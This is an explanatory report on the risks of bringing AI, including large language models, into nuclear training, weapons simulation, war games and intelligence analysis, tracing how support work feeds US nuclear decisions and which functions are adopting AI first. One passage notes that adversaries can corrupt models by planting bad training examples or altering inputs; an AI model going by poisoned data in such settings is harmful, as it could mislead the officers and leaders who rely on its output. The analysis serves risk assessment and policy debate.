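# Risks of AI in nuclear training, simulation, war games and intelligence analysis

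## Support functions and how their products reach nuclear decisions

The forces, commands, laboratories and agencies that build, maintain, plan for and operate a state's nuclear weapons make up its nuclear enterprise. Most of the people in it will never take part in a decision to use a weapon. They train missile and submarine crews, simulate how an ageing warhead would behave, play war games and study other countries' arsenals. These are support functions, also called non-decisional functions, which inform or prepare nuclear operations without deciding on or ordering weapon use. Artificial intelligence (AI) will probably enter this work before it enters the systems that warn of an attack or carry launch orders, and researchers have studied its risks in support functions less than in those systems. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States.

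These support functions mainly serve nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a formal statement of American nuclear policy, lists five essential functions of NC3: detecting and characterising an attack; adaptive planning, which means revising nuclear plans as circumstances change; bringing decision-makers together in conference; receiving and executing the President's orders; and managing and directing the forces. That review is still the latest of its kind. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that the Pentagon chose in 2026 to carry out a less formal "nuclear strategy review".

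*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that NC3 consists of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which also serve conventional forces. All of them must meet what *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls the "always/never rule", which requires that the weapons always work when the President orders their use and never work without that order. The missions of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) include nuclear operations, running the NC3 enterprise and assessing missile threats (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

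Other states have different arrangements. China has a simpler system with less Cold War hardware to replace, according to Saltini and colleagues, while India and Pakistan have more centralised structures under collective political oversight. The route from support work to a decision must differ too, though little public material describes it.

The four support functions relate to the five functions of NC3 in different ways. Intelligence analysis comes before detection because it provides the warning system with information about what an adversary owns and how that adversary normally behaves. It also provides information to planners. War games are used alongside planning. Simulation helps with planning but also covers the weapons themselves, which are outside NC3. Training prepares people to execute orders and manage forces.

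The boundary between NC3 and its support functions is not firm. A background paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) includes an older list of NC3 functions, which puts intelligence collection under "situation monitoring" and training under "force management". Elsewhere, the same publication describes training and intelligence-related work as "NC3 adjacent". A rule about AI "in NC3" may or may not cover a crew simulator, depending on which list its drafters had in mind.

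### From a product to a decision

In the American warning procedure that Saltini and colleagues describe, the system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems, such as an infrared satellite and a ground radar, have detected the threat. Senior officers at a command centre can then check the alert against further sources before deciding how to respond. In practice, how closely an officer examines the second source, and how readily that officer reports doubt to superiors, depends a good deal on the habits that were rewarded during years of exercises. If every false alarm in a simulator carries the same small giveaway, crews will learn to look for it, and they may report a real false alarm as an attack because the giveaway is missing. The design of an exercise can therefore affect what a President hears in the first minutes of a crisis.

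Simulation results reach decision-makers more slowly and through more people. The United States has observed a moratorium on nuclear explosive tests since 1992, so its laboratories judge the condition of warheads by inspecting hardware, running experiments short of a nuclear explosion and using computer simulations for what they can't test. Each year the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the directors of the national security laboratories and the commander of STRATCOM assess whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and whether testing needs to resume. The Department of Defense acknowledges that a shortage of hardware to inspect and of chances to test makes these assessments harder as warheads stay in service longer. A physicist's calculation that an aged component still performs within its margin can therefore become part of a laboratory director's assessment, and then of a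 finding that two cabinet secretaries endorse. Decisions about whether to refurbish a warhead, and the President's decision about whether to keep the moratorium, may rest on that finding.

When the Department of Defense builds operational plans and sets posture and readiness, it wants to reduce the risk that the United States will misread an adversary or unknowingly cross that adversary's threshold for nuclear use. The means it names include war games, simulations and intelligence analysis, which are meant to give leaders "actionable insights". For example, players on the adversary's side of a war game might treat an attack on a certain radar as the start of a nuclear strike. The game's report would record this, and planners might then remove the radar from a conventional target list, or keep it and add a warning. Planners write such plans in advance partly to save time in a crisis, when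 a President chooses from a menu of prepared options. By then the finding may be several years old, and the menu may not show where it came from.

How often this happens is hard to establish, because the plans are secret. The best-known American example, the 1983 game Proud Prophet, mainly shows that people can keep citing a game's result for decades. *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, an article in the advocacy-leaning outlet Common Dreams, still cites the game as proof that a "limited" nuclear war could escalate beyond control. That citation does not establish that the game changed any plan, but it does indicate the kind of question for which officials need games. The Arms Control Association notes with alarm that the Pentagon official in charge of the current strategy review reportedly wants more "credible" options for regional nuclear war.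 No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought such a war, so planners have no past case from which to learn how the other side would respond.

Intelligence reaches decisions by a slow route and a fast one. On the slow route, for example, an analyst judges with some degree of confidence that a country is preparing more launchers, and the judgement goes into a leader's briefing. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 24* also requires the President to send Congress the intelligence community's high-, medium- and low-confidence assessments of whether the United States will have significant warning of a strategic surprise when decisions following a posture review would alter nuclear strategy, guidance, plans or options.

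Intelligence analysis reaches nuclear decisions fastest through databases. When sensors report a launch, decision-support software computes the trajectory while analytical tools compare the tracks with intelligence databases, to help judge whether the alarm is genuine. Saltini and colleagues add that targeting draws on the outputs of warning and decision support. An entry that an analyst made without time pressure thus informs a judgement that officers must reach in minutes. Its wording can matter as much as its content. Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the global risk programme at the Federation of American Scientists, contrasts two alerts that could describe the same photograph, a green box reading "missile fueling identified" and a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected".

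### Authority, influence and the human in the loop

Nobody in these four cases made a decision about using a nuclear weapon, so the term "non-decisional" is accurate. But it describes only who holds authority, and the work can still strongly influence that person's decision. This is especially so in a system where leaders choose quickly among options that others have prepared, based on evidence that others have filtered.

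Support work usually passes through many hands and allows time for criticism, so someone should catch a bad product. Specialists at the federation's 2025 meeting on AI and NC3 similarly worried less about AI output that people can validate and don't have to use under time pressure. But while people may have months to challenge a war-game finding before it enters a plan, a President choosing from that plan in a crisis has no practical way to reopen the finding. Some products are also hard to check however much time there is. A second analyst can re-examine a satellite image, but short of war, nobody can test a claim about how an adversary would respond to a limited nuclear strike.

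The phrase "human in the loop", which generally means that a person must approve or perform a given step, leaves the same gap between authority and influence. The Department of Defense promised in 2022 to keep a person in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to start or end nuclear use, and General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, repeated the promise to the Senate in 2025. For support functions, the important word is "informing", which could cover the intelligence judgement and perhaps the war game, or only the warning message and the briefing that follows. The text does not define which actions count as "critical".

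Congress gave narrower examples in its policy statement in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Hays quotes. It said that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, such as the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the requirement for positive human action in executing a President's decision. All three safeguards concern carrying out orders, so a language model that drafted part of an intelligence summary would not directly affect any of them.

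Neither text requires that the human be able to judge the machine's work, so an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen satisfies the rule as well as one who evaluates it. The classic example of an officer who did evaluate it is Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty on 26 September 1983 when the Soviet Oko early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles. Petrov judged the alarm false and did not report an attack to his superiors. He was a human in the loop in the full sense because he formed his own view and acted on it. Anthony Aguirre, head of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, retells the episode in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists. He argues that people rarely decide the machine is wrong, and that those who approve its output may no longer control or fully understand the process they are part of.

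### Three kinds of software and how they fail

"AI" covers systems that fail in different ways. Rule-based software, the oldest kind, follows if/then statements that people wrote. The United States already uses it in several parts of its nuclear forces, for example to fuse data from multiple command centres for early warning. It fails in situations its programmers did not foresee, but an engineer can find and read the rule responsible.

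Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data instead. In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson divide them into predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI classifies, detects or forecasts. It can find missile launchers in satellite images, flag odd sensor readings or estimate when a part will break. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound. Its main form here is the large language model (LLM), which learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. An LLM could write a training scenario, play a foreign leader in a war game or summarise a hundred intelligence reports. Even specialists often cannot explain why a machine-learning system gave a particular answer, so there may be no faulty rule for the engineer to find.

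Hallucination, the confident production of false output, is a fault particularly associated with LLMs. An LLM may describe a nonexistent missile brigade as fluently as a real one, so readers cannot detect the error from the style. Both predictive and generative systems suffer from distribution shift, which occurs when conditions in use differ from those in the training data. A detector trained on pictures of launchers in summer may miss them under snow or new camouflage. Adversaries can also cause errors by planting bad examples in the training data or by changing an input in ways no human would notice.

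Distribution shift is likely in nuclear work because the events that matter most have hardly ever happened. Even with plenty of data on routine patrols, developers have almost none on nuclear crises. Aguirre points to one tempting way around the shortage, in which an LLM invents crisis scenarios and developers train it on them before using it to support human judgement. However many scenarios the model trained on, it would gain no new evidence about real crises. A training tool would also become a source for decisions without anyone having planned the change.

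### The 2025 workshop and its ranking of risks

The most direct public assessment of AI in these functions comes from a one-day meeting that the Federation of American Scientists held in Washington on 27 February 2025, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. The 30 participants came from government, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. In its report, published that June, the federation concluded that training, simulations, war gaming and other intelligence-related functions "might be ripe for the use ...", but that the risks and limitations of using it there were neither well understood nor well explored. This is expert opinion from a single unclassified meeting, and the participants ran no tests. They were considering the technology of early 2025, when a background paper still described AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) as rudimentary.

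They also sorted possible uses by risk, in the absence, as they noted, of any official American guidance for doing so.

| Use of AI | Participants' view | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics, predictive maintenance, force management | Lower risk | Could improve safety with little effect on control of the weapons |
| Early warning | Lower risk | Rule-based software already combines the data streams |
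| Communications; surveillance and reconnaissance | Concern rose once generative AI came into question | False output could mislead human judgement |
| Planning, targeting, decision support | Higher risk | Planning needs extensive data on adversaries, grounded in fact rather than theory |
| Training, simulations, war gaming, intelligence-related work | Possibly ripe for AI | Risks poorly understood; no overall level assigned |

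Some of these placements are open to question. The publication lists early warning as lower risk, yet it also describes the Petrov incident, in which an early-warning system gave a false alarm. The participants seem to have had in mind the modest job that software does in early warning today. The rating would be hard to defend if a learned system were added to interpret the sensor data.

Planning poses a more serious difficulty. The participants put it among the higher-risk uses of AI, but thought the functions that supply it might be well suited to AI. If an LLM plays the adversary in a war game and planners adopt the result, AI has influenced the plan, even if it is banned from the planning software itself. The report raises a related concern, that people may use AI analyses for purposes nobody intended, but its main example is the overlap between conventional and nuclear forces.

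The participants' general criteria are more useful than their individual ratings. They considered AI most beneficial where the stakes are low, the measures of success are clear, real data exist and people can oversee the work. They considered it most dangerous where the stakes are high, facts to check against are scarce and oversight is less practical. The four support functions meet the criteria for beneficial use to different degrees. In training, an instructor can watch a crew practise a checklist and see whether it gets the steps right. Warhead simulations can be checked against old test records and new experiments, though not against new nuclear explosions. Intelligence analysis varies by question. A count of launchers may later be confirmed or corrected, but a judgement about a leader's intentions may never be. War games about nuclear escalation meet the criteria least well, because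 there are no real cases of the outcome they explore.

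## Which functions are adopting AI first

Convenience probably influences where an organisation first uses AI more than safety does. A staff officer can use a chatbot as soon as it is available on an office computer, whatever experts think of the risks. A new radio for carrying launch orders takes years to engineer and test, and any AI inside it can't be used until the radio is ready. So nuclear organisations may well adopt AI in a different order from the one participants in the 2025 workshop would have chosen.

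### What makes a function adopt early

Machine-learning systems need plenty of digital data. Satellite images, spare-parts records and transport schedules can provide it, but an instructor's impression of how a missile crew handled a drill may exist only in a notebook. In intelligence, the volume of data also creates demand for machines to process it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) gives this as a reason to expect more machine learning around NC3, where simpler automation has been used for decades.

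The data must also reach the computer that runs the model, which requires modern networks and some willingness to share. Admiral Richard Correll, STRATCOM's commander since December 2025, complained in an August 2026 speech that intelligence data often stays inside individual agencies and commands, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

A general-purpose tool that all staff already have avoids another delay, because a unit can use it without writing a requirement, winning a budget or choosing a contractor. Adoption is also easier when people have time to check the output, as they do with a draft memo but not with a missile warning.

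Finally, some equipment needs nuclear certification, a formal finding that it meets the standards for use with nuclear weapons. General Stephen Davis heads Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the country's bombers and land-based missiles. In his April testimony to the Senate, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, Davis (2026) described a recent review of more than 4,200 pieces of nuclear-certified equipment and counted the certification of a new transporter for missile payloads as a major milestone. If a transporter has to go through this process, an AI model that its developer updates every few months would be hard to certify, since each update could change how it behaves. This is an inference, because Davis did not discuss how the rules would treat such a model. An office chatbot with no connection to weapons presumably would not need certification.

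Most NC3 hardware fails several of these conditions. Davis told the Senate that the systems the President relies on have a Cold War-era architecture. The Minuteman III missile, which contains NC3 equipment, has been on alert for 55 years, and the command is tracking 410 risks from ageing parts that could affect its availability. The Air Force has looked for unused components in a retired NASA 747 to keep four E-4B airborne command posts flying. Equipment this old is unlikely to have the computing power or connections that a modern AI model needs.

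The obstacle posed by old hardware won't last. In 2024, U.S. Strategic Command described moving its old NC3 systems to modern information technology, and Hays argues that modernisation should build AI in rather than merely replace hardware and software. In August 2026, Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported Correll's remark that the Pentagon was renewing its missiles, submarines and bombers, modernising NC3 and integrating AI at the same time. Each replacement of an old component removes one practical reason for keeping AI out, so limits that obsolete hardware once imposed must then come from policy.

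Cyber defence is the one exception in NC3 so far. Davis said that his command was using machine learning to detect intrusions and attempts to overwhelm its networks, the only use of AI he linked to NC3 in his testimony. Scharre and Depp, two analysts of military AI, gave the same example in a June 2026 interview with the defence publication War on the Rocks. Cyber defence suits early adoption because network traffic is digital and plentiful, and software can monitor it without carrying any orders. But defenders may have to act on an alert within seconds, so a function can evidently adopt AI early without meeting every condition.

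### Chatbots across the department

The best-documented adoption is across the Department of Defense as a whole, not in a particular nuclear function. In December 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial LLMs, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. By the end of August 2026 the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to Fortune (2026), and the department was adding military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) had announced the addition of ChatGPT in February, about six months earlier.

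Reported user figures for GenAI.mil are hard to compare. OpenAI's announcement described a platform "used by 3 million" people, which is the size of the whole workforce. At about the same time, *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, from the trade news site DefenseScoop, put the number of unique users at just over a million. In June, the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using the platform, compared with only 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). The December figure looks too low, because SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* reports about 700,000 users for an earlier Pentagon chatbot, NIPRGPT, although this article from a special operations association is not a strong source. The two figures almost certainly count different things, and part of the apparent growth may consist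 of people who changed tools. The totals also don't distinguish an officer who uses the platform every day from one who tried it once.

These totals also don't separate missile wings or STRATCOM's headquarters from the rest of the department, so the evidence that nuclear personnel use AI is indirect. All but one of the military services had declared GenAI.mil their standard AI platform within about two months of its launch. In April, DefenseScoop (2026) listed the Air Force and the Navy, which together operate all American nuclear delivery systems, among the services that had adopted it. Posters in the Pentagon said that the department highly encouraged employees to use it. People in nuclear jobs likely have access to it, and it is only slightly less likely that some of them have used it at work, but it is much harder to say which tasks they use it for.

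Classification used to limit those tasks. According to the SOAA article, the first GenAI.mil products could handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Since war plans and most intelligence assessments are classified, a nuclear unit could properly have used the tools only for unclassified work, such as drafting a lesson on general safety rules or summarising published research on Chinese missiles. In May 2026 the department announced products for classified networks. If nuclear staff have them, they can now use an LLM to work on classified intelligence reports. However, approval for a network does not establish which offices use the product or for what.

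By April, staff had also built 100,000 AI agents on the platform. Many may be trivial, such as a helper that fills in a form, but they let people who cannot program automate parts of their own jobs. At Global Strike Command, an airman who had taken a coding course wrote an application called the Nuclear Operations Centralized System, which replaced a large collection of outdated trackers. Davis credits it with saving more than 10,000 working hours a year. He did not describe it as AI, but the example suggests that a tool built by staff can become part of routine nuclear operations without starting as a large procurement programme that outsiders would notice.

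### What the nuclear commanders have confirmed

When officials talk about AI, they tend to blur what their organisations do now with what they would like to do. Correll's public remarks in 2026 include both current uses and hopes for future ones.

In June, Correll gave a joint interview with General Randall Reed, head of U.S. Transportation Command, which moves American forces and equipment around the world. The headline of the resulting DefenseScoop article, *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI*, overstates its contents. The two commanders said that their staffs were increasingly using AI and machine learning to plan routes and manage assets faster. This counts as confirmed use, at least on the commanders' word. Most of the detail came from Reed, whose command uses AI to predict how weather and sea conditions will speed up, slow down or reroute a movement.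 Correll spoke more generally of faster "decision loops" and new insights. On nuclear capabilities, he promised to be very deliberate about which technology STRATCOM uses and to keep a human in the decision-making loop.

Logistics was an early area of AI adoption. Speakers at STRATCOM's 2024 deterrence symposium thought AI was already bringing significant changes to logistics and decision-making, according to *Dispatch from the 2024 STRATCOM Deterrence Symposium* by IGCC, a University of California research institute. Some also worried that poor training data could lead to escalatory decisions.

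Correll discussed far more functions in his August speech at an intelligence conference in Tampa, but confirmed less about current use. He said that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them, and that it could supply decision-support tools and war-gaming systems to model missions quickly. He also said that the first country to harness AI responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". These statements are about what AI can or should do. On deploying new technology, he said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" and needed to do more to turn demonstrations into tools that commanders depend on.

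He also warned that adversaries could use advanced AI to produce convincing disinformation at scale, or to support targeting in ways that shorten the time for decisions, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026). This warning is in some tension with the other half of his speech. If adversaries are adding disinformation to what reaches American commanders, a tool that processes more information faster will also take in more disinformation, unless someone checks where the information came from.

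Davis's testimony covers missiles, bombers, communications, exercises and personnel, but mentions machine learning only in connection with cyber defence. This is only weak evidence that the command uses no other AI, because such testimony is meant to secure funding and contains nothing classified. The testimony does give a concrete reason to expect delay in adopting AI for training. The simulators for the B-52, a nuclear bomber, are too outdated for crews to rehearse missions, and technicians cannot update them to match the aircraft's new engines and radar. Global Strike Command plans to have their replacement in place by fiscal year 2030. Of these two bombers, the B-1B, which belongs to the conventional force and has no nuclear mission, is getting newer training technology first. It is receiving a modernised simulator and a digital twin, a computer model of the aircraft that supports training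 and helps predict when parts will fail.

### Intelligence reaches nuclear staff from outside

The use of AI in intelligence analysis is better documented, though not in nuclear work. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) writes that the military used AI there to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which greatly reduced targeting time.

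These tools can affect a nuclear command that has not adopted them. STRATCOM relies on data that the Defense Intelligence Agency collects, and the same intelligence agencies serve both conventional and nuclear customers. If an analyst elsewhere used a model to sort satellite images or summarise intercepted messages, the finished assessment may reach STRATCOM with nothing to show that a model was used. A survey of STRATCOM's own AI tools would miss this. Intelligence therefore probably brings AI into nuclear work earlier than commanders' statements about their own systems would suggest.

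Planned tools would bring intelligence analysis closer to early warning. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use, announced in September 2026 that it would develop tools to combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi also cites machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the U.S. Space Force. To reduce the number of false tracks operators must handle, it uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. Both are development projects, and human operators still interpret sensor data in today's semi-automated early-warning systems. But the Defense Innovation Unit's proposed tool would serve both analysts and warning officers, and if both came to rely on it, any policy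 distinction between the two functions would matter less in practice.

Claims about forecasting are harder to assess. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the Air Force awarded Rhombus Power a $200 million contract for an AI platform for strategic decision-making. According to the magazine, the company's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 78% were accurate. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the software was predicting, since some events are easier to forecast than others. The article argues that such forecasts could encourage a strike on an adversary's missiles before launch. The contract is documented, but the link to nuclear operations is largely the writer's inference, supported by a report that the company tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client.

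### Planning as a borderline function

Planning is hard to classify as either support work or decision-making, because planners write the options from which a President would choose. The two also overlap in the job of STRATCOM's commander, who, according to the Congressional Research Service, develops the operational and planning requirements for nuclear forces and takes part in nuclear command and control.

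The confirmed use of AI in planning concerns logistics, which is closer to nuclear targeting than it seems. Reed explained that AI allows Transportation Command to give Correll options sooner, so that Correll can use them to develop his own options for manoeuvre faster.

Suppose a plan includes sending nuclear-armed bombers towards an adversary as a signal, and the bombers need tanker aircraft to refuel them in flight. A routing model forecasts bad weather and calculates that the tankers would arrive too late. Transportation Command therefore offers two schedules instead of three, and STRATCOM's planners drop the bomber option because neither schedule supports it. Leaders value that option partly because they can recall bombers after take-off, which they cannot do with missiles. Dropping it was correct if the forecast was right, but if the forecast was wrong, the error has removed one of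 the slower and more reversible responses from the President's menu, and the President has no reason to ask about an option that isn't listed.

Correll could keep his promise about human decision-making throughout this example, since people chose the schedules, wrote the plan and made the final decision.

Global Strike Command is also upgrading its nuclear planning software to the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System, which Davis describes as a single tool that unifies older mission-planning systems and lets people work together in real time. He mentioned no AI in it, but a unified system would meet two of the conditions for early adoption by putting digital data in one place and providing a modern network to carry it. Adding an AI model later might then be a software decision, which is usually quicker and less visible than buying new hardware. Planning will probably adopt AI in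 stages. Adoption has already begun in transport and scheduling, while target selection and the design of nuclear options should come later if commanders are as deliberate as they promise.

### How far nuclear operations lag behind

In the June interview, Scharre and Depp judged that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" while the department concentrated on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office work. This was an expert assessment without figures, but the official record supports it, as does the account of Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control at the National Security Council under the previous administration. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast interview, he recalls that nuclear specialists generally felt they had enough problems already, including large modernisation programmes, and wondered why they needed to discuss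 AI as well. However, the introduction to the same interview describes AI as starting to "creep into" NC3 and early warning.

Planning and intelligence analysis, two of the areas on which the department is concentrating, also inform nuclear decisions, so the judgement can also be read as less reassuring.

### Other nuclear-armed states

Most evidence about other countries concerns what they have promised. In November 2024, China and the United States declared that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. When War on the Rocks asked how far other nuclear powers had gone in using AI, Scharre and Depp began with this agreement and called it a valuable first step that left much work to do. A Chinese analyst who used an LLM to assess American submarine patrols would not breach it, nor would an American analyst who used one to assess Chinese patrols.

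Saltini and colleagues observed that China has less Cold War hardware to replace than the United States, so old equipment may hold back AI less in China's NC3 than in the American system. This inference does not establish that China has installed AI in its NC3.

States do not always automate support functions first. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to get launch orders to its missiles even if an attack had killed the leadership. The system automated part of the final stage of the launch process decades before LLMs could summarise reports. The ChinaTalk discussion between Vaddi and Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear arms, includes the claim that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command while the United States does not. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a motive to automate other than convenience.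 However, Perimeter predates modern AI and is little evidence of how Russia uses such AI in training or analysis.

None of these sources establishes whether Britain or France uses AI in nuclear support work. The two countries' forces, networks and rules differ from those of the United States, so it would be a mistake to assume that they are adopting AI in the same way.

### A likely order for the United States

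The functions below are ordered by when each is likely to begin regularly using modern AI, including LLMs, in work that serves nuclear forces. Adjacent functions could easily be in the reverse order, especially in the middle of the list. Training appears late because of the simulators, although instructors with access to GenAI.mil could already be using it to prepare lessons. Weapons simulation is hard to place because the nuclear laboratories run their own computing systems and could be well ahead of the military services.

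| Likely order | Function | Evidence | Confidence in the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office and staff work | Confirmed across the department, with 1.7 million GenAI.mil users; use by nuclear staff is an inference | High |
| 2 | Logistics and transport planning | Confirmed by the heads of STRATCOM and Transportation Command in June 2026 | High |
| 3 | Intelligence analysis | Confirmed in conventional operations in Iran; use on nuclear questions is an inference | Medium to high |
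| 4 | Cyber defence of NC3 | Davis describes machine learning in this role, and Scharre and Depp mention it too | Medium to high |
| 5 | Weapons simulation | Inference from digital data and computing power at the laboratories | Low |
| 6 | War games | Stated intention; Correll said in August 2026 that AI can provide war-gaming systems | Low to medium |
| 7 | Design of nuclear options | Inference from AI in logistics planning and from new planning software, for which Davis mentioned no AI | Medium that it follows logistics; low on timing |
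| 8 | Crew training in simulators | Inference from outdated B-52 simulators, with replacements due by fiscal year 2030 | Low |
| 9 | Early warning | Stated intention to combine sensor and intelligence data; human operators still interpret warnings | Medium |
| 10 | Carrying and executing launch orders | Inference from old hardware, certification and official promises of human control | High |

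## Training and exercises

Crews who operate nuclear weapons spend much of their working lives rehearsing for an attack. Nearly all their experience of one comes from exercises, so a flaw in the exercises can affect how they would act in a real attack. Instructors could bring AI into this training by using an office chatbot, well before anyone replaces the simulators.

### How crews train

American missile officers work in pairs in underground launch control centres and practise in replicas of those rooms at their bases. Instructors simulate equipment faults, security alarms and launch orders, and the officers respond from checklists. They also take regular written tests. Each of the Navy's Ohio-class ballistic missile submarines has two crews that alternate at sea, and the crew ashore trains in simulators. Bomber crews train in simulators and on real flights. Davis told the Senate that the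 inadequate B-52 simulators were among the biggest causes of reduced readiness, and that their replacement would connect crews to joint training with other units.

Larger exercises involve many of these people at once. Davis reported that in Global Thunder 2026 the bomber force set a command record for continuously preparing aircraft for missions, and the missile wings carried out an unarmed test launch. He also reported that ten critical nuclear career fields were on average only 80% staffed. If the shortage includes instructors, commanders have a reason to automate part of what instructors do.

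Command-post crews practise judging warnings. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, described three levels of telephone conference for evaluating them. Duty officers evaluate a detection in a missile display conference. If it might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference adds the President, and by the time of the report, nobody had convened one for a real warning.

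On 6 October 1977 Jimmy Carter became the first President to take part in a simulated missile attack conference, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified records. The organisers chose an attack by land-based missiles because it "would give time for dialogue", whereas missiles from submarines would have left only minutes. This was reasonable for a first lesson, but it meant the President rehearsed one of the easier versions of the problem.

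### Writing scenarios

An instructor can produce a scenario with an LLM by supplying the training objectives, the relevant procedures and perhaps some earlier scripts. The model returns a storyline, a timed list of events and the responses the crew should give. This could save days of work and replace a small stock of scripts that crews come to recognise. An experienced instructor can catch many factual errors by reading the script, such as a radar detecting a launch outside its field of view. It is harder to notice that a collection of scripts is skewed, because each script may look fine by itself.

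A collection of drills with few ambiguous cases can cause negative training, which is practice that teaches the wrong response. Suppose a generator produces 200 warning drills in a year. In 95, satellites and radars clearly report the same attack. In another 95, one sensor reports something and the others detect nothing, and the correct answer is a false alarm. The remaining ten contain mixed evidence. A crew can learn to treat agreement between sensors as an attack and disagreement as a false alarm. It will then get all 190 clear drills right and score 95% for the year, even if it misjudges every mixed case.

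This rule could have failed badly on 15 March 1980, when Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands during troop training. The missiles were real, so any number of working sensors could have agreed about them, but officers had to convene a threat assessment conference to settle where they were going. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) that the "fan" of possible paths for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

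Under this rule, a crew that has learned to treat disagreement as proof of a false alarm might also dismiss a genuine warning that arrives after stray and erroneous data. Hart and Goldwater asked whether command posts could have handled a real attack in that situation.

A model that generates exercise scenarios might well produce few ambiguous ones. An ambiguous warning may have several defensible answers, so it is harder to write an answer for, and to mark, than a clear attack. Human designers can also be tempted to leave out inconvenient scenarios. General Robert Rosenberg, a former National Security Council staff member, recalled a Carter-era exercise in which planners playing the adversary destroyed the American command and intelligence centres, and "the exercise ground to a halt". Designers who want everyone to get a full day's practice have a motive to avoid that scenario.

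The proportion of attacks in the drills matters too. Suppose a pattern of mixed evidence is three times as likely to appear during an attack as during a false alarm. If half the warnings in training are attacks, a crew that sees this pattern should put the chance of an attack at 75%. If only one warning in a thousand were an attack, the same pattern would imply a chance of about 0.3%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an illustration, but real warnings were certainly attacks much less often than warnings in a typical drill were. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences held in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America, and none of those threats was an attack.

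Drills have to include more attacks than reality does. Crews that almost never practised responding to an attack would be slow to do it, and those that saw a thousand false alarms in a row would probably stop taking alarms seriously. Trainers can still decide how many ambiguous cases to include, mark those cases separately and tell crews how the drills differ from what has really happened. An instructor who just asks an LLM for 200 realistic scenarios leaves those decisions to the model.

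### Playing other people

An LLM could also play the people a crew talks to during an exercise, such as a radar operator, a maintenance chief or an officer at another command post. The instructor gives the model a role and the facts that person would know, and it replies to whatever the crew says. Small units could then practise without borrowing staff to read the other parts. This is less ambitious than playing a foreign government in a war game, because a radar operator has far fewer choices and an instructor who knows the job can judge whether the replies are plausible.

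An LLM that plays a colleague in an exercise is likely to be too helpful. It tends to answer promptly, fluently and in complete sentences, even when it has little information. Real colleagues may talk over one another, misunderstand the question or not know the answer. During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw missiles on its screens while NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, reported none. Hart and Goldwater described "an air of confusion" even after everyone had concluded that the data were wrong. Crews that practise only with clear speakers may be poorly prepared for such confusion.

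A model also can't supply information its designers never had. Before Carter's exercise, the planners of the nuclear war plan had written a thick decision handbook by guessing what a President would want to see. Carter found its options too complicated and asked for a shorter checklist. He also objected to the number of people on the call. His deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, recalled that there were more than 20 and that Carter asked how he could take advice from people he didn't know. The handbook was changed as a result. If an LLM had played the President from the planners' own documents, it would probably have behaved as they expected, and the exercise wouldn't have revealed the handbook's problems.

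### Tutoring

An AI tutor uses manuals and course notes to answer a trainee's questions and to produce explanations, hints and practice questions. It may invent a step in a procedure or teach an outdated one. An outdated step is harder to notice because the trainee can find it in a genuine document. Until June 1980, for example, SAC's duty officer had instructions to send crews to their bombers and tankers on any indication of a missile attack. After the false alarms that month, under most conditions the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data arriving directly from the sensors. A tutor using a manual from before the change would have taught officers to skip this check.

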